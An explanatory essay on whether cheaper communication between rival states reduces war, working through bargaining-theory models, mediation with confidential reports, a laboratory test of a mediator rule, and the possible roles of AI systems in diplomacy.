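# Does cheaper communication between rival states reduce conflict? The evidence, and what it implies for AI-mediated diplomacy

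## How talking could prevent a war, and what "cheap" means

Scholars of international relations have long asked whether rival states fight less when they can talk more easily, and governments have mostly acted as though they do. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Other pairs of rivals have since built hotlines, which are standing direct links between governments or militaries, meant for use in a crisis. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed on a channel for incidents involving AI and on a memorandum about crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

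Talking has recently become cheaper. A language model (an AI system, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, that learns from text to read and write language) can translate a diplomatic note in seconds, draft the reply and continue a negotiation through the night for almost no money. This should make the world safer if wars start because messages arrive late, garbled or not at all. If wars start for other reasons, cheaper messages may do nothing, or may even do harm, since a government can produce threats and false assurances as cheaply as honest warnings. Which of these to expect depends on why states fight when they could talk.

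### The puzzle of war

Most of the modern literature starts from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). The article points out that both sides lose lives and money in a war that eventually ends in some division of whatever they fought over, so both would have been better off agreeing to that division beforehand. They may fail to do so because their leaders are irrational, or because those leaders don't die in the wars they order. Fearon set both explanations aside and asked whether two leaders who correctly estimate the losses, and bear them, could still end up fighting.

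A small example shows why this is hard. States A and B dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and A wins with probability 0.6. Whoever wins, A loses 15 and B loses 5 from the fighting itself, in the same units.

- By fighting, A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45.
- By fighting, B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35.

A will therefore take no less than 45 in a deal. B will take no less than 35, so A can get at most 65. Both sides prefer any share for A between 45 and 65 to war, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs of war. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. It cannot be empty as long as war is costly to at least one side.

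In this example, both sides expect to gain by fighting (45 and 35 are both above zero), yet a deal is still better for both. *Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005), a university lecture built on Fearon's argument, makes the same point with a different example. This refutes the common idea that wars happen when each side expects a profit. Force also shapes the deal even when nobody uses it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war moves up to between 65 and 85. A deal can therefore be unfair and still leave both sides better off than war would.

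The argument rests on three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it; leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and the prize must be divisible. Critics most often attack the last, because thrones and holy cities are hard to divide. Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but doubted that many prizes are indivisible by nature, since states can pay each other money or trade one issue against another. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over which prince should have the Spanish throne, but even there the two candidates could in theory have taken turns. Slantchev adds that leaders sometimes declare a prize indivisible as a bargaining tactic, in which case we still need to explain why they chose to do so.

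### Four ways to miss the deal

If a deal nearly always exists, something must keep states from finding or trusting it. Fearon argued that only two explanations really hold up when leaders are rational: they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they can't make binding promises. Accidents and panic also belong on the list, because people who hope hotlines and translators will prevent war usually have those causes in mind.

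An **accident or misreading** can start inadvertent escalation, a conflict that grows against the wishes of both sides. The trigger could be a radar fault, a pilot off course, an exercise that looks like an invasion, or a badly translated sentence. Even when no equipment fails, Fearon noted, analysts in two capitals can look at identical facts about weapons and tactics and reach different conclusions, because the world is complicated and people reason about it imperfectly. A prompt, clear message could correct the mistake before anyone acts on it. But the recipient has to believe the message, and a state preparing an attack would also claim to be holding an exercise.

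**Fear of being struck first.** Crisis stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first out of fear that the other will. It can fail in two quite different ways. In one, neither state wants to attack, but each would rather attack than wait to be hit. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and Fearon thought it "would seem easily resolved by communication", since both sides want the same outcome and need only find out that they do. (The economist Thomas Schelling had worried that mutual fear could feed on itself even so; the political scientist Robert Powell later argued that between rational adversaries it would not.)

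Fearon illustrated the other way with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the territory example, suppose that attacking first adds 5 points to a side's chance of winning. A must now get at least 50 to keep the peace, and B will let A have no more than 60, so the range shrinks from 20 to 10. An advantage of 10 points reduces the range to a single point, and with a larger one, no division would satisfy both sides. A message of reassurance could end a stag hunt, but a gunslinger has little reason to believe the other's promise not to shoot. Fearon doubted that many wars arise purely from this problem. He found no sign that European leaders in July 1914 thought war unavoidable for this reason alone, even though they held extreme views about the value of attacking first. He thought it more likely that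 the advantage narrows the range and makes every other problem worse.

**Private information with a reason to bluff.** Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Resolve is how much cost a state will bear in war rather than give way. Suppose A does not know whether B's cost of war is 5, as before, or 25, in which case B would settle for as little as 15 and leave A with 85. A thinks there is a 70% chance that the cost is 25. If A asks for 65, B will accept in either case. If A asks for 85, it has a 70% chance of getting 85 and a 30% chance of a war worth 45 to it, for an average of 73. So A asks for 85 and knowingly accepts a 30% risk of war. Slantchev, who works through a similar case, insists that if war comes, A has lost a gamble rather than made a mistake.

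B can't prevent this just by saying which sort it is, because a soft B has every reason to claim to be tough. A message helps only if a bluffing B would lose too much by sending it. States also hide strength. Before the war of 1904, as Fearon recounts, Russian leaders were almost sure they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan could not close that gap by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

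**The commitment problem** arises when both sides are fully informed but can't make a deal because both can see that one of them will later have reason to break it. This usually happens when power is shifting. In Slantchev's example, A and B divide a territory worth $10 billion now and another $10 billion in ten years. A would win a war today with probability 0.75, but B is growing stronger, and in ten years A's probability of winning will be 0.25. A war costs each side $1 billion. If A fights now, it can expect $14 billion over the two periods. Suppose B offers A the entire territory today. In ten years B will be strong enough to insist on at least $6.5 billion of it, so A would get at best $10 billion now and $3.5 billion later, or $13.5 billion. That is less than A expects from fighting now, so it attacks even though B has nothing more to offer.

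A promise from B not to press its advantage cannot fix this, because everyone knows what B will want in ten years. A message could help the two sides arrange something firmer, such as an outside guarantor or a transfer of the assets that would make B strong. Better information also does not always make peace more likely. Britain gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia and fought over Poland a year later. In Slantchev's reading, the earlier deals were possible mostly because Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted, and it went to war once it had learned enough about his aims.

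### Two kinds of cheapness

Communication can become cheaper in two senses, and answering the question depends mostly on distinguishing between them.

Suppose you are buying a used car from a seller who lives abroad and speaks another language. Ten years ago you might not have managed it. Now a phone translates your messages both ways, and you can ask whether the car has ever been in an accident and read the answer, "never", within a minute. Transmission cost, the time, money and effort needed to get a message across and understood, has fallen almost to zero. But the translation doesn't make the answer more trustworthy. You would trust it if the seller faced a high cost of lying, meaning whatever the seller stands to lose by making a false statement. A seller with a shop and a reputation has something to lose. A seller who offers a written one-year guarantee has more, and the guarantee is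 persuasive because somebody with a wrecked car would not dare to give it. Economists call such an act or statement a costly signal. The bare word "never" is cheap talk, because it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked when it arrives.

The same difference exists in diplomacy. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was prompt and plainly worded, but according to Fearon it had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." German leaders knew that Russia would say such a thing whether or not it meant to fight, so a faster telegraph would not have made the warning more convincing. Fearon then proved that, in a simple model of such a crisis, a free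 announcement can leave the risk of war unchanged.

Making messages easier to send should therefore matter most where the two sides want the same thing and only need to find that out, as with an accident or a stag hunt, and much less where one side gains by deceiving the other. It can also make messages less credible. If a personal letter from a head of government used to take effort, that effort was weak evidence that somebody cared, and a machine that writes a thousand such letters removes that evidence. A minister who can blame a false statement on the software may also lose less by making it.

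### Four jobs for an AI intermediary

"AI diplomacy" can mean any of four jobs done by an AI intermediary, an AI system that operates between two states. These jobs affect the two prices differently.

A *translator* turns one side's words into the other side's language and is supposed to add nothing. It lowers transmission cost, and it typically fails by mistranslating in a way that causes the misreading it was meant to prevent.

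A *drafter or adviser* works for one government, which sees its output first. Officials have begun to speak openly about using AI this way. According to АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), the Russian presidential envoy Kirill Dmitriev described asking an AI system what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then how to make the text better reflect Russia's position. Such a tool may help a government understand its rival, but it may equally help that government bluff well.

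A *negotiator* exchanges offers with the other side on a government's behalf, within limits the government has set. It matters a good deal whether the system's offers are binding, because an offer the government can later disown is cheap talk.

A *mediator* is a third party that carries messages or proposes terms but cannot enforce them. Both sides may tell it things in confidence, so it matters whether they trust it to keep secrets and favour neither side. Trust is a different kind of problem when the mediator is an AI system built by one of the rivals or by a company based there.

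### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models of bargaining can show whether, and under which assumptions, a message could make any difference between people who reason well, but not how often those assumptions hold in an actual crisis. In a laboratory, researchers can let some pairs of players talk and keep others silent, so that any difference in how often the pairs fight comes from the talking. But students playing for a few dollars are in a very different position from a cabinet deciding on war.

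Statistics on embassies, telegraphs and wars cover real relations between states over many decades. But states choose where to open embassies, often where relations are already good, so it is hard to separate the effect of an embassy from the reasons for opening it. Historians of hotlines and of translation can examine a single case more closely, tracing who received which message, when, and whether anyone believed it. However, they can't observe how the same crisis would have gone without that communication, and they tend to study cases that nearly ended badly.

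The evidence on AI is newer. Some studies put language models in charge of imaginary states to see how they act. Researchers can repeat such a crisis hundreds of times, but it is unclear how far the results apply to a ministry where people make the decisions. Other studies test AI systems that help ordinary people bargain or settle disagreements, usually with little at stake. Governments' own accounts show that officials use these tools, but seldom show what would have happened without them.

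## What bargaining theory says about free talk between rivals

In the territory example, A did not know whether B was resolute, meaning a war would cost it 5, or soft, meaning a war would cost it 25. A could have asked for 65, which either kind of B would accept. It asked for 85 instead because that demand would yield 73 on average, even with a 30% chance that B was resolute and would fight, leaving A with 45.

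Now suppose the two capitals have a perfect telephone line. Before A makes its demand, B can say "I am resolute" without giving anything up. If A believed this, it would demand only 65 and leave B with 35. A soft B that admits to being soft gets 15, so it will say "I am resolute" too. Because A hears the same sentence from either kind of B, it learns nothing. It still demands 85, and the risk of war is still 30%.

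If A puts the chance that B is resolute at q, asking for 85 is worth 85 − 40q to A on average, which drops below 65 once q passes one half. A message that raised A's estimate from 30% to a little over 50% would therefore prevent the war. A free claim of resolve can't raise the estimate, because a soft B makes it just as often as a resolute one.

Suppose instead that a soft B loses something by making a false claim, whatever A does next. A soft B that is believed gets 35 instead of 15, a gain of 20. If it would lose more than 20 by lying, only a resolute B will make the claim. A can then ask for 65 when it hears the claim and 85 when it doesn't. B accepts in both cases, so there is no war. A's average rises from 73 to 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 65 = 79. A resolute B gets 35, the same as it would have expected from fighting, so A gains everything the two sides save by not going to war.

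A smaller penalty reduces the risk of war without eliminating it. If the penalty for lying is 10, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) in which a soft B bluffs three times out of seven. A claim is then as likely to be true as false, and A gives way to half of the claims. A bluff therefore has an even chance of gaining 20, so its expected gain of 10 just offsets the penalty. War happens when a resolute B tells the truth and A doesn't give way, so the risk is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. For any penalty k between 0 and 20, the same reasoning gives a risk of 0.3 × (1 − k/20).

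This formula does not include the cost of sending a message, so sending a claim faster or translating it better does not change the risk of war, as long as the claim arrives. The risk depends on the cost of lying. If a new technology made every message instant but also cut the cost of a false claim from 25 to 10, the risk of war would rise from zero to 15%.

### Would a better procedure help?

The war might result from A's power to make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, so counteroffers, an arbitrator or a longer conference might do better. Nobody could check every possible procedure one by one, but *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) covers them all at once using a theorem called the revelation principle.

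Any bargaining procedure can be replaced by a machine to which each side reports its private information, and which then makes the moves that side would have made. In an equilibrium of the original procedure, neither side can gain by changing its moves, so neither can gain by lying to the machine. Both sides can therefore tell the truth and get the same outcome as before. To prove that no procedure can guarantee peace, it is enough to prove that no arrangement in which both sides tell the truth can. Fey and Ramsay added the condition that either side can always choose war, even after seeing the proposed settlement.

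Fey and Ramsay found that when only the costs of war are secret, a procedure can guarantee peace. In the territory example, an arbitrator could propose 60 for A and 40 for B, matching their chances of winning, and both sides would prefer this to war whether B is soft or resolute. But any such procedure must give a soft B as much, on average, as a resolute one. Otherwise the soft B would imitate the resolute one, as it did on the telephone. Peace is therefore certain only if the settlement doesn't depend on B's resolve, which is what A wanted to learn by talking. In their setup, which has no separate penalty for lying, there must be some risk of war wherever resolute states do better than soft ones. And an A that can make demands has little reason to accept arbitration, since it would give up an average of 73 for a certain 60.

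Secrets about military strength are harder to deal with. Suppose each side's army is either good or bad, with equal chances, and only its owner knows which. A good army beats a bad one 80% of the time, and two armies of the same quality have even odds. The owner of a good army then expects to win 65% of the time. With the same costs of war as before, 15 for A and 5 for B, an A with a good army would want at least 50, and a B with a good army would want at least 60. Because bad armies can pose as good ones, a peaceful procedure would have to give every A at least 50 on average and every B at least 60, but the prize is worth only 100. No procedure can guarantee peace here, however much the two sides talk. An outside power could guarantee it by adding 10 to the prize.

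Fey and Ramsay's historical example is the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight if attacked, but they didn't know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

### When free talk does inform

Despite these results, free talk can sometimes matter. Fearon proved that a free announcement changes nothing in a simple crisis, but he also noted exceptions. In some kinds of bargaining, a free statement can show that a party is willing to negotiate seriously, and rivals who expect to meet again in similar disputes may care about their reputations. Other theorists have since found several more exceptions.

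In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a free message can convey when the sender and the receiver want somewhat different things. Suppose an ally faces a threat equally likely to be any size from 0 to 100, and only the ally knows the size. Its patron wants to send exactly that many troops, but the ally wants 10 more. The ally can't credibly report exact numbers, because it would always add 10. But it can credibly say "small" or "large" if both sides understand "small" to mean below 30. The patron then sends 15 troops for "small" and 65 for "large". An ally facing a threat of exactly 30 wants 40 troops, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to lie. If the ally wants at least 25 more troops than the patron would like to send, even this crude report is no longer credible.

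Free talk can convey finer distinctions when the two sides' interests are closer, and it conveys none in a two-player contest where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives the example of a job applicant who says she is an experienced pilot. An airline can put some trust in her claim, since she would not want to fly a plane she can't land. In diplomacy, a soft B has no comparable reason to avoid being treated as resolute, because it wants the larger share that A would give a resolute B.

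The result may differ if each rival is unsure which policy the other prefers, rather than how hard it would fight. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* found that free talk can then bring about peace and make agreements efficient. A government that misstates which policy it wants may end up with one it dislikes.

**A reputation for honesty.** The political scientist Anne Sartori argued in 2002 that a state will hesitate to bluff, even in private, if a rival who catches it will stop believing it in later disputes. The telephone call example lacked this penalty, which would deter a soft B only if B valued its future credibility at more than 20. A would also have to find out about the lie, and a successful bluff may never come to light. And B would have to expect further disputes in which its word will be useful, so a government fighting for its survival may have little to lose by lying.

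Several scholars, including Robert Jervis and Daryl Press, have criticised the idea that reputation works this way. Trager thinks the idea has support in the historical record but can't explain some important cases, in which governments worried less about what would happen if a rival caught them bluffing than about what would happen if the rival believed them.

**The danger of being believed.** In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and as gently as it could, that it could not promise to stay neutral. No voters heard the reply, Germany moved no troops, and the wording was too vague to put much of its reputation at stake. Yet Russia took the reply seriously. According to a Russian diplomat, it was part of the reason Russia gave up the idea of declaring war on Austria-Hungary.

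Trager argues that the reply was informative because it was dangerous. Both governments understood that an offended Russia might ally with France, Germany's main enemy, and Germany was unlikely to run that risk unless it cared a good deal about Austria-Hungary. The reply was still cheap talk in the technical sense, because the danger came from how Russia might react, not from sending the message. A costly signal is like a message you pay $100 to send, whereas this was like a free message that you hesitate to send because the reader might take $100 from you in response.

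Trager's model has three stages. One state makes a free threat or stays silent. The other, the target, decides whether to go ahead with the disputed action and whether to prepare for war by arming or finding allies. Then either state can attack. If preparations make no difference, threats can't influence anyone, since every state would make them. In a numerical example where preparations do matter, the target initially sees a 14% chance that the other state would fight. A threat carries a 34% risk that the target will arm and attack, so only 46% of the states that could make a threat do so. A threat raises the target's estimate to 31%, and silence lowers it to zero. The target backs down 66% of the time after a threat and never without one.

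Trager reports that free talk reduces the probability of war in his simulations from 14% to as little as 4%. This is hard to reconcile with the figures he gives for the case just described. If 46% of states threaten and 34% of their targets respond by attacking, war should occur about 16% of the time, slightly more often than the 14% without talk. The figure drops to about 4% or 5% if one leaves out attacks on bluffers, the threateners who would not have been willing to fight. So the model gives good reason to think that a free threat can convey information, but weaker reason to think that it makes war less likely.

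The same danger can also keep a resolute state quiet. If its target is likely to arm rather than yield, the state may prefer to look harmless and attack without warning. Trager's example is Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981. A threat would probably have led Iraq to strengthen its air defences rather than stop construction. In the model, some of these surprise attacks hit states that would have given in if warned, and the attacker could have warned them but chose not to. Free threats are therefore informative only in a middle range, where the risk of provoking the target is large enough to deter bluffers but small enough that resolute states still make threats.

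A private threat is less credible than a public one because it is easier to disown, but it is also easier to give in to. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) models a crisis in which both leaders have a public at home, and finds that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one. In the territory example, if A's leader would lose 10 in standing at home by visibly giving way to a threat, settling for 65 is worth only 55. A will then settle only if it is at least 75% sure that B is resolute. If the threat is secret, 50% is enough, so a message that leaves A 60% sure would persuade it to settle only if sent privately.

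Kurizaki illustrates this with the dispute over Alaska's boundary. The private channel helps because it makes giving way easier. It doesn't make B more truthful, so B still needs some other source of credibility to get A from 30% to 60%. The advantage also disappears if the exchange leaks.

Free talk has its largest effect in a model of an arms race driven by mutual fear. Suppose that almost every government would rather have no race, but would arm if it expected its neighbour to. A few, say 2%, would arm whatever happened. Another 5% would arm if they saw a 2% risk that the neighbour would, which raises the risk to 7%. Governments that would have tolerated a 2% risk but not a 7% risk then arm too, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved that under certain conditions this chain always ends in an arms race, however small the share of governments that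 would arm whatever happened.

Every government wants its neighbour to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so each has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which governments still send different messages, and this helps prevent arms races. In a simplified version, there are three kinds of government. A normal government arms only if it is almost sure that the other will. A fairly tough one wants to do whatever the other does. A very tough one always arms. Each can call itself a dove or a hawk. The fairly tough government most wants to avoid guessing wrong, so it says "hawk", which makes the neighbour more likely to arm but reduces the uncertainty about what it will do. The normal and very tough governments care more about keeping the neighbour unarmed, so both say "dove". When two governments both say "dove", each knows that the other is probably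 normal, and normal governments can then safely refrain from arming. If very tough governments are rare enough, talking lowers the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

In this model, friendly messages come from both the most peaceful governments and the most aggressive ones, and they are safe to rely on only because aggressive governments are rare. Baliga and Sjöström compare the model with Britain's dealings with Germany. In 1912, Winston Churchill proposed a pause in building warships for the following year, but Germany took a hard line and both countries kept building. In 1935, Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, and the British thought trusting Hitler was a risk worth taking, though he did not intend to keep the treaties he signed.

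Baliga and Sjöström also name conditions in which talk would not help. If attacking first brings a large advantage, each side may want to strike even when it expects the other to hold back, in which case reassurance has no effect. If the problem is a faulty warning system that may report an attack when there is none, talk about intentions can't solve it either, because neither side doubts what the other wants.

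**Choosing among several outcomes.** Ramsay's own *Cheap talk diplomacy, voluntary negotiations, and variable bargaining power* (2011) models states that talk first and then either fight or negotiate. Bargaining often has more than one equilibrium. If both sides expect A to get most of the surplus, neither gains by holding out, and the same may be true if both expect B to get it. What the states say can determine which equilibrium they play, and therefore whether negotiating looks better than war. Free talk can thus coordinate the two sides, reveal private information and change the probability of war before the crisis begins. The paper shows that such an equilibrium exists, but real governments might not find it. Like every cheap-talk model, this one also has an equilibrium in which the states ignore each other's messages.

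### Paying to be believed

Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal that a state can try when its words alone aren't credible. A leader can sink costs by spending something that is gone whatever happens next, such as the money to keep a fleet at sea for months. A leader can also tie hands by arranging to suffer later if the state backs down, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish the government for breaking.

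Sinking costs can signal resolve when a state that cares more also gains more from being believed. Suppose B might value an island at 100 or at 20, and a naval patrol costs 25. If a patrol would persuade A to leave, only a B that values the island at 100 would gain by sending one, so A can infer B's valuation from seeing the ships. But the method fails in the territory example, where the two kinds of B differ only in what a war would cost them. A soft B would pay up to 20 to make A think it is resolute, while a resolute B would pay nothing because it ends up with 35 whether A believes it or not.

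Tying hands would work there. Suppose B's leader promises on television never to accept less than 35, and would lose 12 in political standing by breaking the promise. If A now asks for 85, accepting is worth only 15 − 12 = 3 to a soft B, while fighting is still worth 15, so a soft B would fight too. The most a soft B would concede is 73. Asking for 73 gives A an average of 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 45 = 64.6, which is slightly worse than a certain 65. So A asks for 65, and there is no war. The promise prevents war by changing what a soft B would accept, and A still doesn't know which kind of B it faces, since both kinds would make the promise.

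The risk is that A's leader can also go on television. If A promises never to accept less than 70 and B never to accept less than 35, the promises add up to more than the whole prize, so at least one leader must break a promise or the two states will fight. Slantchev argues that declaring a city indivisible can likewise win a leader a better deal, but can make a deal nearly impossible if both leaders do it.

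Mobilizing an army combines the two methods. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a government must pay for mobilization whatever happens, and that mobilization also raises its chance of winning if war comes. Mobilization therefore changes the bargain as well as conveying information, and Slantchev finds that many earlier conclusions about crisis signals need qualifying as a result.

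War itself can be a costly signal because fighting makes bluffing expensive in a way that diplomats' talk could not. This helps explain how wars end. In an example from Slantchev's lecture, A will offer B territory worth $2.5 billion once it believes that B is strong. A battle costs a strong B $0.1 billion and a weak one $0.5 billion. If one battle were enough to convince A, a weak B would fight it to get the territory. It takes five battles for a weak B to spend the $2.5 billion it could gain by pretending to be strong. A strong B has spent only $0.5 billion by then, so it still comes out $2 billion ahead.

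If wars mainly settle disagreements about strength and resolve, they should be fairly short, and most wars between states are. Slantchev reports that their median length is under six months and that about 64% of wars since 1815 ended in a settlement while both sides could still fight.

### When there is nothing left to reveal

Civil wars fit this account badly. Slantchev counts 123 between 1945 and 1999, of which 39 lasted more than ten years, and it is hard to believe that the two sides needed a decade to learn how strong the other was. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, adds that leaders in many wars make no serious offers for long periods and fight on to see whether they can win. If private information were the only obstacle to a deal, we would expect them to make offers steadily, as they do in the standard models. Fearon suggests that in some of these wars both sides can see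 deals they would prefer to fighting, but have no way to enforce them.

This is the commitment problem, and perfect communication would not solve it. In Slantchev's example of a rising state, A attacks B because fighting now is worth $14 billion to A and the best deal only $13.5 billion. A would attack even if it could read the minds of B's ministers and see that they sincerely meant to keep the deal, because in ten years B may have different ministers and will be strong enough to insist on more. Neither side has a secret to reveal or a misunderstanding to clear up, so no message would change A's decision.

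A small change in the facts would prevent this war. The best deal would be worth as much to A as fighting if a war cost each side $1.25 billion instead of $1 billion, or if A's chance of winning fell to 30% over the ten years instead of 25%. The two governments could try to agree on a limit to B's army that keeps A's chance at 30% or above. They would need to talk to design the limit, and accurate translation would help them agree on what it covers. But in ten years B will have the same reason to break the limit as it had to break the original deal, so A can accept it only if something firmer than B's word, such as an outside guarantor, will hold B to it.

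## Talking through a confidential mediator: the theory and its laboratory test

An outside guarantor can use troops or money to hold rivals to a deal, but many mediators have neither. They also know less about the dispute than the two governments do, and either government can ignore their proposals. The economist Roger Myerson showed that such a mediator can sometimes help by hearing each side in confidence and not passing on everything it hears, even though a soft B that lies to A on the telephone can tell the mediator the same lie. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, then worked out the best rule for such a mediator to follow in a dispute between states.

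Diplomats call the practical version shuttle diplomacy. The mediator meets each side separately, keeps what each says confidential, and then proposes terms to both. Henry Kissinger made the method popular in the Middle East in the early 1970s.

### How secrecy reduces the risk of war

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each is equally likely to have a strong or a weak army, and only its own government knows which. War shrinks the prize to 0.7. If a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side gets all 0.7. If the sides are evenly matched, each gets 0.35 on average.

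As in the earlier example of good and bad armies, no procedure can rule out war here. A strong side can expect 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.525 from fighting, and the prize is too small to give both sides that much, so a mediator can at most make war rare.

If the two sides tell each other how strong they are, a strong side that knows it faces a weak one will not settle for less than the 0.7 it can get by fighting. Weak sides will therefore claim to be strong unless lying is risky. The only available risk is war, so talks must often fail when both sides claim to be strong. With these numbers, they must fail four times out of five, which gives a weak side 0.4 on average whether it lies or not. Two strong sides meet a quarter of the time, so the risk of war is 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%.

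Now suppose that each side reports its strength to a mediator in private, and that the mediator follows a rule which both sides know:

- If both sides report that they are weak, it proposes an equal split.
- If one reports that it is strong and the other that it is weak, it proposes 0.7 for the strong side and 0.3 for the weak one with probability 5/8, and an equal split otherwise.
- If both report that they are strong, it proposes an equal split with probability 1/2. Otherwise it quits, and war follows.

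A weak side gains nothing by lying under this rule, as long as the other side is honest. If it admits it is weak, it gets 0.5 against a weak opponent and 5/8 × 0.3 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.375 against a strong one, an average of 0.4375. If it claims to be strong, it gets 5/8 × 0.7 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.625 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it gets 0.5 if the mediator proposes an equal split and nothing if the mediator quits, an average of 0.25. The overall average is again 0.4375.

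A strong side will accept 0.7. An offer of half is harder to judge, because the mediator might make it whether the opponent is weak or strong. The chance that the opponent is weak and the mediator proposes half is 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16. The chance that the opponent is strong and the mediator proposes half is 1/2 × 1/2 = 4/16. So a strong side that is offered half should think there is a 3/7 chance that its opponent is weak. Fighting is then worth 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, the same as the offer, so the strong side is just willing to accept, although it would fight if it knew that its opponent was weak.

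War therefore happens only when both sides are strong and the mediator quits, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The mediator cuts the risk of war from 20% to 12.5%.

Secrecy helps by reducing what a weak side gains from pretending to be strong. A side with a reputation for strength now gets 0.625 on average from a weak opponent, instead of 0.7. Because lying is less tempting, the mediator can deter it by quitting half the time rather than four times out of five.

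Hörner and colleagues also compared this mediator with an arbitrator, who can enforce a decision once both sides have agreed to take part. In this example, the power to enforce adds nothing. Strong sides would still refuse to take part if they expected less than 0.525, and weak sides would still lie if lying were safe. The arbitrator would award a strong side 0.625 against a weak one and would have to let strong pairs fight half the time. The mediator achieves the same result by mixing offers of 0.7 and 0.5.

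With these costs of war, secrecy helps only if the chance that a side is strong lies between 40% and about 57%. Above that range, strong sides are so worried about meeting each other that they accept an equal split without a mediator. Below it, a strong side offered half would think its opponent was probably weak, and would fight. The mediator can then do no better than the best direct talk. If war destroys more than a third of the prize, secrecy can also help when strong sides are rarer, because it stops a strong side from posing as weak to find out whether its opponent is weak, and then attacking.

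The rule also requires a mediator that is willing to let a war happen. After hearing two claims of strength, a mediator that wants peace would have good reason to propose an equal split, since two strong sides would both prefer 0.5 to the 0.35 they expect from fighting. But if weak sides foresee this, they expect more from falsely claiming strength (0.5625) than from reporting honestly (0.4375). If every side then claimed to be strong, the mediator would learn nothing. It could offer 0.7 to one side at random and 0.3 to the other, but this would keep the peace only when the side offered 0.3 was weak, which is half the time. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator that can't commit to quitting may be no more effective than direct talk.

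### What players did in the laboratory

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this rule in 12 sessions of 12 people each, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. The prize was 100 points, and players earned $28 on average. In half of the sessions, each player had a 1/2 chance of being strong in any round, and in the other half, a 1/3 chance.

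Every session included 20 rounds of direct talk and 20 rounds with a computer mediator, with a new, anonymous opponent each round. In direct talk, both players first sent a message ("strong", "weak" or nothing) and then either demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out. If the demands added up to more than 100, they went to war. With the computer mediator, they sent the message to the computer and then accepted or refused its proposal. The mediator's rule stayed on a screen at the front of the room. In a further 30 rounds, players took turns as the mediator and could propose whatever they liked.

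| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it (chance of being strong 1/2) | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Weak players who admitted it (chance of being strong 1/3) | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Rounds that ended in peace (chance 1/2) | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Rounds that ended in peace (chance 1/3) | 49% | 40% | 46% |

As the theory predicts, weak players were about twice as honest with the computer as with each other. But they did not reach peace more often. The small differences in peace rates between direct talk and the computer mediator could easily be due to chance, and the rates with the computer were far below the 87.5% and 78% that its rules could have achieved.

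The players' lies account for part of the shortfall. When weak players claimed to be strong, the computer received two claims of strength more often and so quit more often. In the sessions where half of the players were strong, the shortfall also arose because strong players who had reported honestly refused more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

Casella and colleagues trace these refusals to a weakness in the rule itself. If everyone is honest, a strong side offered half is indifferent between accepting and fighting. But if one weak side in ten lies, the chance that the opponent is weak, given an offer of half, rises from 42.9% to 43.7%. Fighting is then worth 0.503, which is just enough to make a strong side refuse. Its reason to refuse becomes much stronger once it expects strong opponents to refuse too, because its answer then matters only when the opponent is weak,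 and fighting a weak opponent is worth 0.7. So in any equilibrium with even a little lying, no strong side accepts half.

The same rule also has an equilibrium in which everyone is honest but strong sides refuse an equal split because they expect each other to refuse. Peace then results only 56% of the time, close to the 55% in the laboratory. But the laboratory players behaved differently. Many weak players lied, and strong players who had been honest accepted 64% of the equal splits. Only 5 of the 72 players in these sessions always did what the most peaceful equilibrium requires.

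The players did much better than they would have by choosing at random, which suggests they weren't just confused. When they were strong, 93% of them came within 5% of the most they could have earned given how the others played, and when they were weak, 64% did. But mistakes that barely reduce a player's earnings can cause a lot of wars.

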